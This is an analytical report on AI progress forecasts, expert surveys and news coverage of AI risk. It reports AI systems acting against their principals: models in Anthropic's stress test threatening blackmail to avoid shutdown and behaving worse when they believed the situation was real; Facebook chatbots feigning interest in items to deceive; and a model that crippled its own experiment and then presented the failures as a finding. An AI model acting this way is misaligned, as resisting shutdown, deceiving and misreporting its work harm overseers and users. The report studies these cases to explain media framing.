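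In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions worth a million dollars each. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The day after the announcement, independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had confirmed the proof (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s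 most famous problem*).

Reporters disagreed about whom to credit. Williams's headline credited the mathematician, while Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credited the machine. The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026) credited both and is the most accurate. The difference matters for judging the forecasts because the panel's question required only substantial help from AI, which Claude easily provided, but a proof by a person working with Claude is weaker evidence that AI can solve such problems alone.

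AI was also doing a growing share of the labs' own research. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the trend is more informative than the exact number.

In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, which included designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. It concluded that the models could not yet automate the work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does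 not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging 82%. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two models score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index.

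The finding that "none met the standard" is less conclusive than it sounds, because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably. Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops each task once a model passes it will always show models failing. But the remaining tasks are ordinary office work, and a model that fails them would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI.

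AI can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't produce a research article that Epoch would accept from its staff. A computer can check a proof, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches and discard the ones that fail, but no program can tell whether a chart is cluttered or whether an article has picked out the right finding. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and he calls the model "jagged" because it is far better at some parts of a task than at others.

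These results show that anyone who thought a famous mathematical problem was decades beyond AI was wrong. But AI has not yet gone from solving such problems to replacing professionals, and Epoch's results give little support to claims that it has. How soon it does may depend largely on whether AI can learn the kind of judgement that nobody can check automatically, which the surveys did not cover.

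### Where researchers agree, and where they don't

Safety research is the response that researchers agree on most. In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give it a higher priority. The question defined it broadly, including work to make AI easier to understand and research on policy. Pillay (2024) wrote in Time that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise it. This is a small but clear attribution gap, because 30% of respondents did not say so.

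Of the researchers surveyed, 54% considered alignment at least a very important problem, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on.

More respondents worried about misuse and social harm than gave high odds of extinction. Asked about the next thirty years, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 73% thought so of authoritarian rulers using AI to control people, and 71% of worsening inequality. Respondents rated how much concern each problem deserved, not how likely it was, so these results don't show that researchers rank extinction last. But a reporter looking for something most researchers worry about would have found it more easily among present harms than among predictions of extinction.

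Researchers were divided over how fast AI should progress. In autumn 2023, some months after the pause letter, 35% of those surveyed said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% preferred faster progress, and 27% chose the current speed. "Experts call for a slowdown" accurately described the letter's signatories but not the whole field. Opinion may well have changed since, particularly after the Hugging Face breach, but nobody has published a comparable survey from 2026.

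Most experts also expect AI to do more good than harm. Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison found that 56% of American AI experts expected it to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, 57.5% of experts expected the same. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

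Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. About 58% of the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Yet 55% of a smaller group of them, who answered a question about other people's concerns over future AI risks, attributed those concerns largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Perhaps they thought the public was afraid of the wrong things.

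## What studies of news coverage have measured

Shakeel Hashim thinks journalists scoff at AGI, Nirit Weiss-Blatt thinks they spread panic about AI, and Timnit Gebru thinks they help the industry hype it. Each can cite real articles. Researchers measure how common each kind of article is through content analysis, which means coding a sample of articles by fixed rules and counting the results. Up to late 2024, the counts fit Gebru's complaint better than Weiss-Blatt's. Business was the leading subject in most studies, and in the largest sample only about 3% of AI articles mentioned a threat to humanity. Nobody has published a comparable count for September 2026, when warnings of extinction were widespread.

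### Business news, before ChatGPT

In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), a study published by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, Brennen and Nielsen examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. They concluded that journalists often amplified companies' self-interested claims and treated AI mainly as a private commercial matter. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release about the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Elon Musk appeared in 12% of articles.

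The study's best-known figure is that 33% of sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Nielsen describes this as a share of the unique sources in the coverage, but the press release reported it as a third of articles. The two measures can differ widely. If each of three articles quotes one executive, one academic and one campaigner, industry supplies a third of the sources but appears in every article. American studies usually count articles, so their figures for industry are much higher, but this doesn't necessarily mean that industry has more influence.

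*Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up about which academics reporters quote, reports that academics were about 17% of the British sources. As the title suggests, a quoted professor may not offer a view from outside the industry.

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) examined 399 articles published between January 2009 and September 2018 in The New York Times, The Washington Post, USA Today, the Los Angeles Times and the New York Post. Three graduate students coded each article's topics, sources, tone, benefits and risks. Business and the economy was the main topic of 35% of articles. 65% of articles cited somebody from a company, and 29% cited a scientist.

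Some benefit of AI appeared in 53% of the newspaper articles and some risk in 48%. "Threats" was the main topic of 34 articles, or 8.5%. The students also rated how specifically each article discussed a risk. Threats to human existence scored relatively low, while misuse and job losses scored high. That matters for the early warnings because readers can do little about a danger that nobody explains. The sample was proportional to the number of articles each newspaper had published, and well over half of those available came from The New York Times, so the results mostly describe that paper.

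Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues later reviewed 30 studies of AI coverage. According to Nielsen, most of this research found a strong increase in the number of articles and "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". CAIS, a German centre for internet research, also describes the coverage as mostly optimistic, but its summary relies partly on Chuan and colleagues, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

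*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found a cautious tone in 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, dated July 2021 to June 2022. The study is not evidence about current coverage, because the articles predate the release of ChatGPT and the rise of generative AI.

Graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables. Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46% of articles, and costs were more prominent in 37%. The Wall Street Journal, which writes for investors, supplied 100 of the 208 articles and was by far the most positive of the three. Without it, the result reverses, with costs more prominent in 46% of the remaining 108 articles and benefits in 34%.

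Even in critical articles, alarm was rare. The most common drawback, mentioned in 53% of all articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" rarely appeared, and journalists who used them tended to criticise them as unrealistic. Disappointment with AI was more common than grand promises. For example, The New York Times described IBM's Watson, a system once famous for winning a television quiz, as a lesson in "technological hype and hubris".

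Vicsek and colleagues also recorded whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion. They counted both company staff and university researchers developing the product as having a stake. Of the 52 articles that quoted only people with a stake, 71% mainly emphasised benefits, compared with 12% of the 41 articles that quoted no such people. Activists appeared in eight articles, seven of which emphasised costs.

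This doesn't prove that the sources determined the tone. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the people who made the product, while one investigating a biased algorithm will look for its critics. Some journalists also resisted their sources. Of the New York Times articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 38% still emphasised costs, compared with 7% of those in The Wall Street Journal.

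### More worry after ChatGPT, but little about extinction

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), by researchers at the University of Málaga, compares 1,682 headlines about AI from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The headlines come from one national and one regional newspaper in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. Their number rose from 273 to 1,409. Positive sentiment fell by 26% and negative sentiment rose by 59%.

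The Málaga researchers also built an index to measure "AI anxiety", the impression that AI is a kind of alien that acts independently of people. The index uses nine features of a headline's wording, which they chose from a longer list that included AI as the subject of the sentence, words about the future, question marks, and scenarios such as a machine uprising. After ChatGPT's release, the index rose by 61% in the regional papers and fell by 7% in the national ones.

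The regional figure is probably unreliable. The Guardian and The New York Times published the most headlines, and the ten newspapers together published only 273 before ChatGPT, so some regional papers must have contributed very few. The nine features are also only loosely related to each other, with a reliability score of 0.59, when researchers usually want at least 0.7. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement about extinction, so it covers the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google but almost none of the reaction to that statement.

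Another early study, which Nielsen quotes, concluded that British headlines about generative AI swung between AI's "promising potential for solving societal challenges" and warnings of "imminent and systemic dangers". On this evidence, newspapers both promoted the technology and frightened people about it, which an average of positive and negative headlines would hide.

In the largest study of risks, Allaham and colleagues collected 42,853 English-language articles published by national outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify and classify the harms each article reported, including both harms that had already happened and ones that people feared. About 38% of the articles (16,312) reported at least one harm.

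Of the articles that reported a harm, 7.2% covered existential risk, which ranked fifth of six categories. Societal risks such as job losses and political deception appeared in 50.6% of these articles, legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination in 32.9%, and effects on people's minds, such as over-reliance on AI, in 14.2%. Content safety, which includes sexual images made without consent, appeared in 8.3% and environmental damage in 1.9%. One article could fall into several categories.

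The 7.2% is a share of only the articles that reported harm. It amounts to about 1,180 articles, or just under 3% of the whole sample. The category was also broad, since it included loss of control and misaligned AI as well as human extinction. Stories about killer machines were therefore a small share of AI news in those years.

When Allaham and a colleague classified 1,060 harms by hand, they agreed with each other almost perfectly, but GPT-4o put about 15% of the harms in a clearly wrong category. The study therefore reports only the categories in which the model found at least 70% of the cases the human coders found. Even if the model missed 30% of the articles about existential risk and included none by mistake, the true share would be below 4% of all AI articles. The rank of existential risk is less certain than its share, because the researchers had identified twelve categories and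 dropped the six that the model classified badly.

A 34-month average also doesn't show whether stories about extinction were rare for most of the period but common in May and June 2023, when readers were most likely to notice them.

Counting risks and benefits doesn't capture the drama that both kinds of story can share. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research by João Magalhães and Rik Smit on coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. They found more criticism and uncertainty than the usual complaint about hype would suggest. They call the coverage a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI, and journalists also take part. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change.

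In this drama, AI is certain to arrive and only its consequences are uncertain. Magalhães thinks that by presenting AI as inevitable, journalists "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech", even when they were critical, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist it. As with criti-hype, an article that says "AI will transform everything, perhaps disastrously" can frighten readers and still help a company, because it omits the possibility that people will decide not to build or use AI. But the idea of a drama describes how journalists tell the story, so it can't show how often they exaggerate.

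### Left, right and abroad

In the British study of 2018, right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised discrimination, privacy and other ethical questions. A few years later, Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins found no strong polarisation in British headlines about ChatGPT and AI. Headlines may be too short to show such differences, or the newspapers may all have been covering the same story, ChatGPT.

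*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found differences among American outlets. The study covers the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It uses the same news database, months and AI model as the 27-country study, so the two are not independent. The team identified 12,385 articles that reported harms and sorted the 7,893 American ones by their outlet's political leaning, as rated by the website Media Bias Fact Check.

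| Share of articles reporting each type of harm | Left-leaning US outlets | Right-leaning US outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use of AI | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning outlets did, but meant something different by it. Their examples included an image generator that portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour, and chatbots biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on the arrest of a pregnant woman whom a facial recognition system had wrongly identified.

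Both sides also wrote about the safety and failures of AI systems, but left-leaning outlets concentrated on software that didn't work properly, such as chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that might "annihilate" humankind or escape human control. In the 27-country study, existential risk also appeared in a larger share of right-leaning outlets' articles about harms (9.1%) than of left-leaning outlets' (6.8%). Outlets rated least biased reported less on nearly every type of risk.

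These differences are small, and right-leaning outlets supplied only about 460 of the American articles. The findings may also be out of date. By September 2026, President Trump and his adviser David Sacks were dismissing the warnings, which could have made right-leaning outlets more sceptical of them, but nobody has checked whether this happened.

National differences are clearer for present harms than for extinction. Among articles that reported harms, 44.6% of those in South African outlets covered socioeconomic or environmental damage, compared with 25.1% in Israeli outlets. Israeli outlets had the highest share covering discrimination and toxic content, at 25.9%, and Indian outlets had the lowest, at 15.5%. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the legacy of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain why South African and Israeli journalists write so much about discrimination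 and toxic content. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. In the 27-country study, existential risk got the most attention in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9% of articles on harms, and the least in Africa.

Nielsen also cites Weili Wang and colleagues, who compared Britain, China and India from 2011 to 2022 and found that each country's debate about AI reflected its own priorities and fears. In Latin America, news coverage was much more optimistic than social media posts, according to an index cited in *An Alien in the Newsroom*. The index rated 42% of news items as optimistic and 13% as pessimistic, compared with 23% and 31% of social media posts.

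### Why the results conflict

The studies by Chuan, Vicsek, the Málaga researchers and Allaham seem to disagree about whether AI news is positive, cautious or increasingly negative. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team chose to read and count.

| News studied | Dates | Which articles qualified | What the coders read | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five US newspapers | Jan 2009 to Sept 2018 | Any that mentioned "artificial intelligence" | 399 whole articles | Benefits in 53%, risks in 48% |
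| Three US dailies | July 2021 to June 2022 | AI was a main subject and came up in the title or first paragraph | 208 whole articles | Benefits prominent in 46%, costs in 37% |
| Ten European and US newspapers | June 2022 to May 2023 | AI or a model's name in the headline | 1,682 headlines | Negative sentiment up 59% after ChatGPT |
| Outlets in 27 countries | Jan 2022 to Oct 2024 | Any of 41 AI keywords | 42,853 whole articles | Existential risk in just under 3% |

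The choice of search words affects results most when the subject is rare. A search for "artificial intelligence" also finds phone reviews, company results and obituaries of computer scientists, so warnings make up a smaller share of the articles. Nearly all the articles found by a search for "superintelligence" would mention danger. Someone could use the first search to argue that the press ignores the risk of extinction, and the second to argue that it is obsessed with that risk, even if they described every article accurately.

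The choice of subject can have the same effect. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) found that 47% of 498 Danish articles were positive and 32% neutral. But the study included only articles about AI in companies, where good news about efficiency is common and human extinction is an unlikely topic.

Large samples aren't necessarily representative. For their 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues could get the text of only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages, so their results describe free news better than subscription news. Vicsek and colleagues, by contrast, studied three elite newspapers, whose readers aren't typical. Leaving out one of those newspapers changed their overall result from positive to negative.

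Studies of headlines and studies of whole articles can also give different results. For example, coders who read only the headline of CNN's story about the employees' July letter could record different requests from coders who read the whole story. Headline studies are better evidence of what people see as they scroll, while studies of whole articles are better evidence of what journalists reported.

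An article's tone is a poor guide to how much danger it describes. The headline "AI still can't book a flight" is negative but reassuring to anyone worried about superintelligence. A headline saying that a new AI could end humanity and that its maker is hiring might count as negative, positive or both. This explains how Vicsek and colleagues could find so much criticism and so little fear, since over half of their articles mentioned AI's shortcomings. For the same reason, the rise in negative headlines after ChatGPT is not by itself evidence of panic about extinction.

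Finally, academic research takes time. Chuan and colleagues published their results within about a year of the last article they studied, but Vicsek and colleagues took three and a half years. At the slower pace, a study of news coverage from September 2026 would come out in 2030.

Allowing for these caveats, the studies fairly consistently find that companies have had a large part in AI news and that extinction has had a small one. They don't show that the news mostly promotes the technology, since an article about a useful product may be accurate. They also don't show that journalists never exaggerate the danger, since a newspaper could rarely mention extinction and still exaggerate the risk when it does. To measure exaggeration, researchers would have to compare each article with what its sources had said, and none of these studies did that.

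### What nobody has measured yet

The newest figures come from *Perceptions of AI* (2026), a report by the media-monitoring company CARMA. It covers 6,006 articles published between January and June 2026 by 500 outlets in 45 markets. Its subtitle, "A power shift from productivity tool to strategic infrastructure", suggests that AI was still largely a business story. The sample predates the employees' letter, Jacob Coxon's resignation, and OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach.

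Studies of AI coverage in general can't show how journalists cover AGI. Dominic Watters of the University of Sussex is studying that question. *Expecting AGI*, Watters's 2026 conference paper, examines how American national newspapers present AGI as urgent and inevitable, and how expectations of it have changed. The paper's abstract gives no counts.

A good study of news coverage in September 2026 would also include the months before and after. It could run from June to November, to cover both the requests for an option to slow down and the later calls for regulation, and use the same months of 2025 for comparison. CAIS's *MeMo:KI* project in Germany already works in a similar way. It has analysed AI articles from the country's 34 widest-reach online and print outlets every month since 2021. Because the method stays the same, a sudden change in the results is more likely to reflect a change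 in the news.

The list of outlets should include news agencies, local television sites and newspapers behind paywalls. Hundreds of sites may publish the same agency story, so researchers should count it once when they measure what journalists wrote, and once per site when they measure what the public could have read. Ideally, they would also record how many people saw each story. *Digital Journalism*'s special issue on AI hype, introduced by *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), treats hype as partly a product of the algorithms that distribute the news, and a count of published articles doesn't measure the effect of those algorithms.

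The study would need two samples. The first, drawn at random from all AI news, would show how common warnings were. Its size depends on the change that researchers want to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from a share p₁ to a share p₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, they need about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

articles from each period. If existential risk appeared in 3% of AI articles in 2025 and 6% in autumn 2026, n would be about 745. Chuan's 399 articles or Vicsek's 208 would be too few, even though both are reasonable samples for studying common subjects such as business.

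A random sample of 745 articles would still contain only about 45 that mentioned extinction, so the second sample should consist entirely of articles about the warnings, perhaps 300. Two people would code each article without seeing each other's answers, comparing it with the original letter, post or essay. They would record whether the article kept the hedges, whether it attributed the claim to the right people, and whether it reported what those people wanted done. They should code the headline and the body separately. An AI model could then code thousands more articles if the researchers first checked it against human coders on each question, because a model can score well on average and still get one category badly wrong.

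To measure selection, researchers would need a list of what journalists could have covered, because news coverage alone doesn't show what was left out. They could list all the major safety reports, incident disclosures and studies of present harms from those six months, and record how much coverage each received.

The same data could test whether warnings displace coverage of present harms, as long as the researchers recorded the number of articles as well as percentages. Suppose an outlet normally publishes 100 AI articles a week, 40 of them about present harms. During the scare it publishes 200, with 60 about extinction and still 40 about present harms. The share of articles about present harms has halved, but the number has not changed.

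Hashim, Weiss-Blatt and Gebru could each be wrong. If Hashim is right that reporters don't take the danger seriously, articles about the warnings should be few, dismissive or missing the evidence. Weiss-Blatt's complaint implies that headlines are more certain and more frightening than the sources they cite. If the warnings distract from present harms, as Gebru's side argues, articles about those harms should decrease as articles about extinction increase. More than one of these could be true, perhaps at different outlets.

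Some of the evidence may not last, because news sites rewrite headlines after publication. Some also give search engines a different title, as Axios did. Anyone studying what readers saw that month will need copies saved at the time.

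## How a research finding changes on its way to a headline

A finding about AI usually starts in a paper or in a system card, the document in which a company describes its tests of a new model. The company summarises it in a blog post or press release, and a news agency or specialist reporter writes that up. Editors elsewhere add their own headlines, and many people see only a headline and a picture on a phone. Writers tend to cut the test conditions first, because a summary has little room for them. Agencies shorten quotations, which can make it unclear what the speaker was talking about. Headline writers, who are often not the reporters, keep the most striking words. The version people share may contain only a company's name and something alarming that a machine did.

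Research on health news suggests that a lot of exaggeration is already in a story when it reaches journalists, who usually get the blame for it.

### Exaggeration that starts in the press office

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. The study compared each release with the original paper and with the resulting news coverage, which totaled 668 stories. It looked for advice to readers that was more direct than the paper's, correlations presented as causes, and results from animals applied to people.

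| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| From animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

If every press release had led to the same number of stories, about seven in ten of the stories that overstated a cause would have followed a release that had already overstated it. This is only an association, and some journalists might have exaggerated anyway. But scientists approve the releases about their own work, so they can't blame newspapers alone.

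There was little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) again found a link between exaggeration in releases and exaggeration in news, using material from 2014 and 2015. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) found no good evidence that caveats in scientific journals' releases put reporters off, though press officers often worry that they will.

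AI companies have more freedom than universities to exaggerate. A health journalist can compare a university's press release with a peer-reviewed paper, but when a company tests its own model, it often writes both the research report and the announcement. A company may also want its product to sound powerful. Scientists with nothing to sell can exaggerate too, as the UN panel did in the press release from which IBTimes UK took the word "unravelling".

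### Facebook's negotiating chatbots, 2017

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper about teaching software to bargain. Two chatbots had to divide some books, hats and balls. Each item was worth a different number of points to each chatbot, and neither had access to the other's values. The researchers first trained the software to imitate several thousand negotiations between people. They then let it practise against a copy of itself and rewarded it for the points it won, which made it a better negotiator.

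When both chatbots learned from this practice at once, their messages drifted away from English because the scoring rewarded good deals but not good grammar. The researchers therefore trained only one chatbot and kept the other in its original state. The paper explains this in one sentence. Its conclusion mentions the problem again only as part of a goal for later work, to make the messages more varied "without diverging from human language".

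In its blog post about the paper, Facebook went slightly further, saying the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". In mid-July the business magazine Fast Company asked in a headline whether people should stop AI from inventing languages that humans can't understand. It also printed some of the messages, in which one chatbot kept repeating "to me". By early August, The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", and The Independent's was similar.

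The phrase "their own language" in that headline came almost word for word from Facebook's own post. "Shuts down" made an ordinary change to an experiment sound like an emergency. "Robots" was wrong, because the chatbots were programs that exchanged text. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He pointed out that if changing an experiment's settings counted as unplugging an AI, researchers would be shutting down AI every time they stopped a program.

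The headlines also left out a result from the original paper that was more interesting than the garbled English for anyone worried about AI that deceives people. Although nobody had programmed them to do this, some of the trained chatbots pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later concede it.

### The blackmail test, 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a report on stress tests of 16 models from several companies. In the best-known test, a model handled email for a fictional firm and had instructions to promote American competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs.

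Anthropic's researchers disclosed that they had designed the scenario so that the models had few options besides failing or causing harm. They also thought the models might have used the important facts because they were placed so close together. Nirit Weiss-Blatt is right that the researchers put the model under pressure, but they said so themselves. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of human-like descriptions of software, reproduces a passage of the report in which they say they knew of no such cases in real use.

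The 96% is a share of runs in one artificial scenario, so it doesn't measure how often the same thing happens in ordinary use. Similarly, if 96 out of 100 high-speed crash tests break a dummy's ribs, that doesn't mean 96% of car journeys end with broken ribs. The tests are still useful because they show what happens in bad conditions before anyone meets them on the road.

Fortune's headline reported an "up to 96% blackmail rate" among leading models when something threatened their goals or existence. The highest figure was accurate, but the headline didn't make clear that the threat was fictional. TechCrunch's headline, "Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail", omitted the conditions, although the article explained that Anthropic considered such behaviour unlikely at the time. A month earlier, the BBC had covered a similar test from Claude Opus 4's system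 card under the headline "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". That headline included one condition, and the article added that the model could choose only between blackmail and accepting its replacement.

The more human-sounding language came from Anthropic, which defined agentic misalignment as cases where models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions" and attributed the blackmail to "deliberate strategic reasoning" instead of confusion or error. A reporter who wrote about a scheming machine was therefore staying close to Anthropic's own wording. Researchers can defend these words as descriptions of what the models wrote before they acted, but most readers will probably picture something with a will of its own.

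The headlines left out some details that would have made the result more worrying. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was in a test. This is a reason to suspect that tests can make a model look safer than it is. The headlines also had no room for Anthropic's practical advice, which included requiring a person to approve any irreversible action.

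### The argument about free will, November 2026

The third case began with private remarks, so outsiders had no document to check. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that, according to sources, a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should hand "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. The title shown when people shared the link was *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, while the headline on the page was "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will".

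"Some decision-making power" is much less than free will. The story's second sentence says critics fear people will lose their free will if they start down this road, so the headline turned the critics' prediction into the subject of the dispute. Further down, the story also narrows the "common view" to a consensus "among some employees".

Mills did have evidence about Dario Amodei, who had told The New York Times in February that people would want to hand decisions to AI where lives or safety were at stake. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think people should be rewarded for. Mills also reported that Amodei expected "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", and that Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

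The same day, Amodei replied on X that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, quotes him as calling it "a terrible idea" to let AI govern. He had mixed views on letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

His distinction is a stronger objection to the headline than to the story. It addresses the remark about life-critical cases, since a self-driving car makes life-or-death decisions without governing anyone. But an AI system that decided how to distribute an economy's wealth would come much closer to governing. Amodei had offered that only as a possibility, and had added that the AI's judgements could derive from human values. Axios probably had grounds for its first sentence but not for its headline.

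Axios stood by the report, which a spokesperson said "speaks for itself". Mills wrote a second story, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, that clearly explained Amodei's distinction.

The news agency AFP then reported on the quarrel. Its text ran in Singapore as the Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) and in Canada as BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026). The Canadian headline dropped "free will", so Amodei seemed to be denying that he wanted humanity to surrender as if in a war.

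AFP usefully set the denial beside Amodei's earlier remarks and pointed out that he hadn't addressed them, but it distorted one of those remarks by shortening it. According to Mills, Amodei had predicted in 2024 that AI systems would be "the PIs" (principal investigators, the scientists who run a laboratory) and would order humans or other AI systems around. AFP left out "the PIs" but kept "the leaders" and the ordering around, which made a guess about who will supervise laboratory work read like a forecast about who will rule. The Straits Times also dated Amodei's post to 26 November in its first sentence and to 25 November further down, perhaps because of the time difference, so a reader could have mistaken one post for two statements.

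Of these stories, Newsweek's gives the clearest idea of what the two sides disagreed about, though AFP's was better on Amodei's past remarks. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) described the Axios report as being about "some decision-making power" and attributed the view to "some people inside Anthropic". Castro separates the question of whether machines should govern people from that of how much work people should let machines do alone. Castro also includes Axios's reply and notes that Sam Altman's stated position resembles Amodei's, so the clash was perhaps smaller than the rhetoric suggested.

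### Why reporters get it wrong

All of this happened in one day. Axios published its first story at about ten in the morning, London time, and its story about Amodei's denial less than nine hours later. Newsweek's article, with Axios's reply, was online before eleven that night. A reporter on that schedule has time to read a post on X carefully, but the system card for Claude Opus 4 is more than a hundred pages long, and a reporter who has to file on the day of a launch will often rely on the company's summary.

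Reporters also depend on the companies, because nobody else can describe an unreleased model and a company can decide which journalists get an early look or an interview with the chief executive. Anonymous sources help reporters bypass the press office, but readers then can't judge how representative those sources are. According to Castro, Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI in a story the day before the one on free will. The account of a consensus among some Anthropic employees relied on an unspecified number of "people familiar with internal discussions".

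Few newsrooms have specialists who could judge such claims for themselves. The Tarbell Center, a non-profit that pays for reporting on AI, argues in a fundraising appeal that understaffed technology desks prioritise model releases and funding deals over technical research or longer-term trends. The Center has an interest in saying so, but its argument is consistent with studies that found AI coverage was mostly business news.

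Numbers and pictures can also distort a finding. Editors like a figure such as 96% or 10% because it fits in a headline and looks like a measurement, even when it is one researcher's guess or the highest of many results. The same appeal helped spread the claim that "half of researchers" see a 10% risk of extinction. Editors also need an image for every story, and nobody can photograph a language model. A metal robot fills the space but gives readers the impression that the danger has a body. Axios instead illustrated its free-will story with a cursor cutting the strings of a mannequin's hand.

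### Who pays for AI journalism

Outside money could relieve some of these pressures, and a good deal has already arrived. The Tarbell Center started in 2022 and pays the salaries of journalists who work in other organisations' newsrooms. According to its *Fellowship* page, fellows train for three months and then work as reporters for nine. Fellows earn $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows, who need at least seven years' experience, earn $115,000 to $135,000. Hosts have included CBS News, Time and MIT Technology Review.

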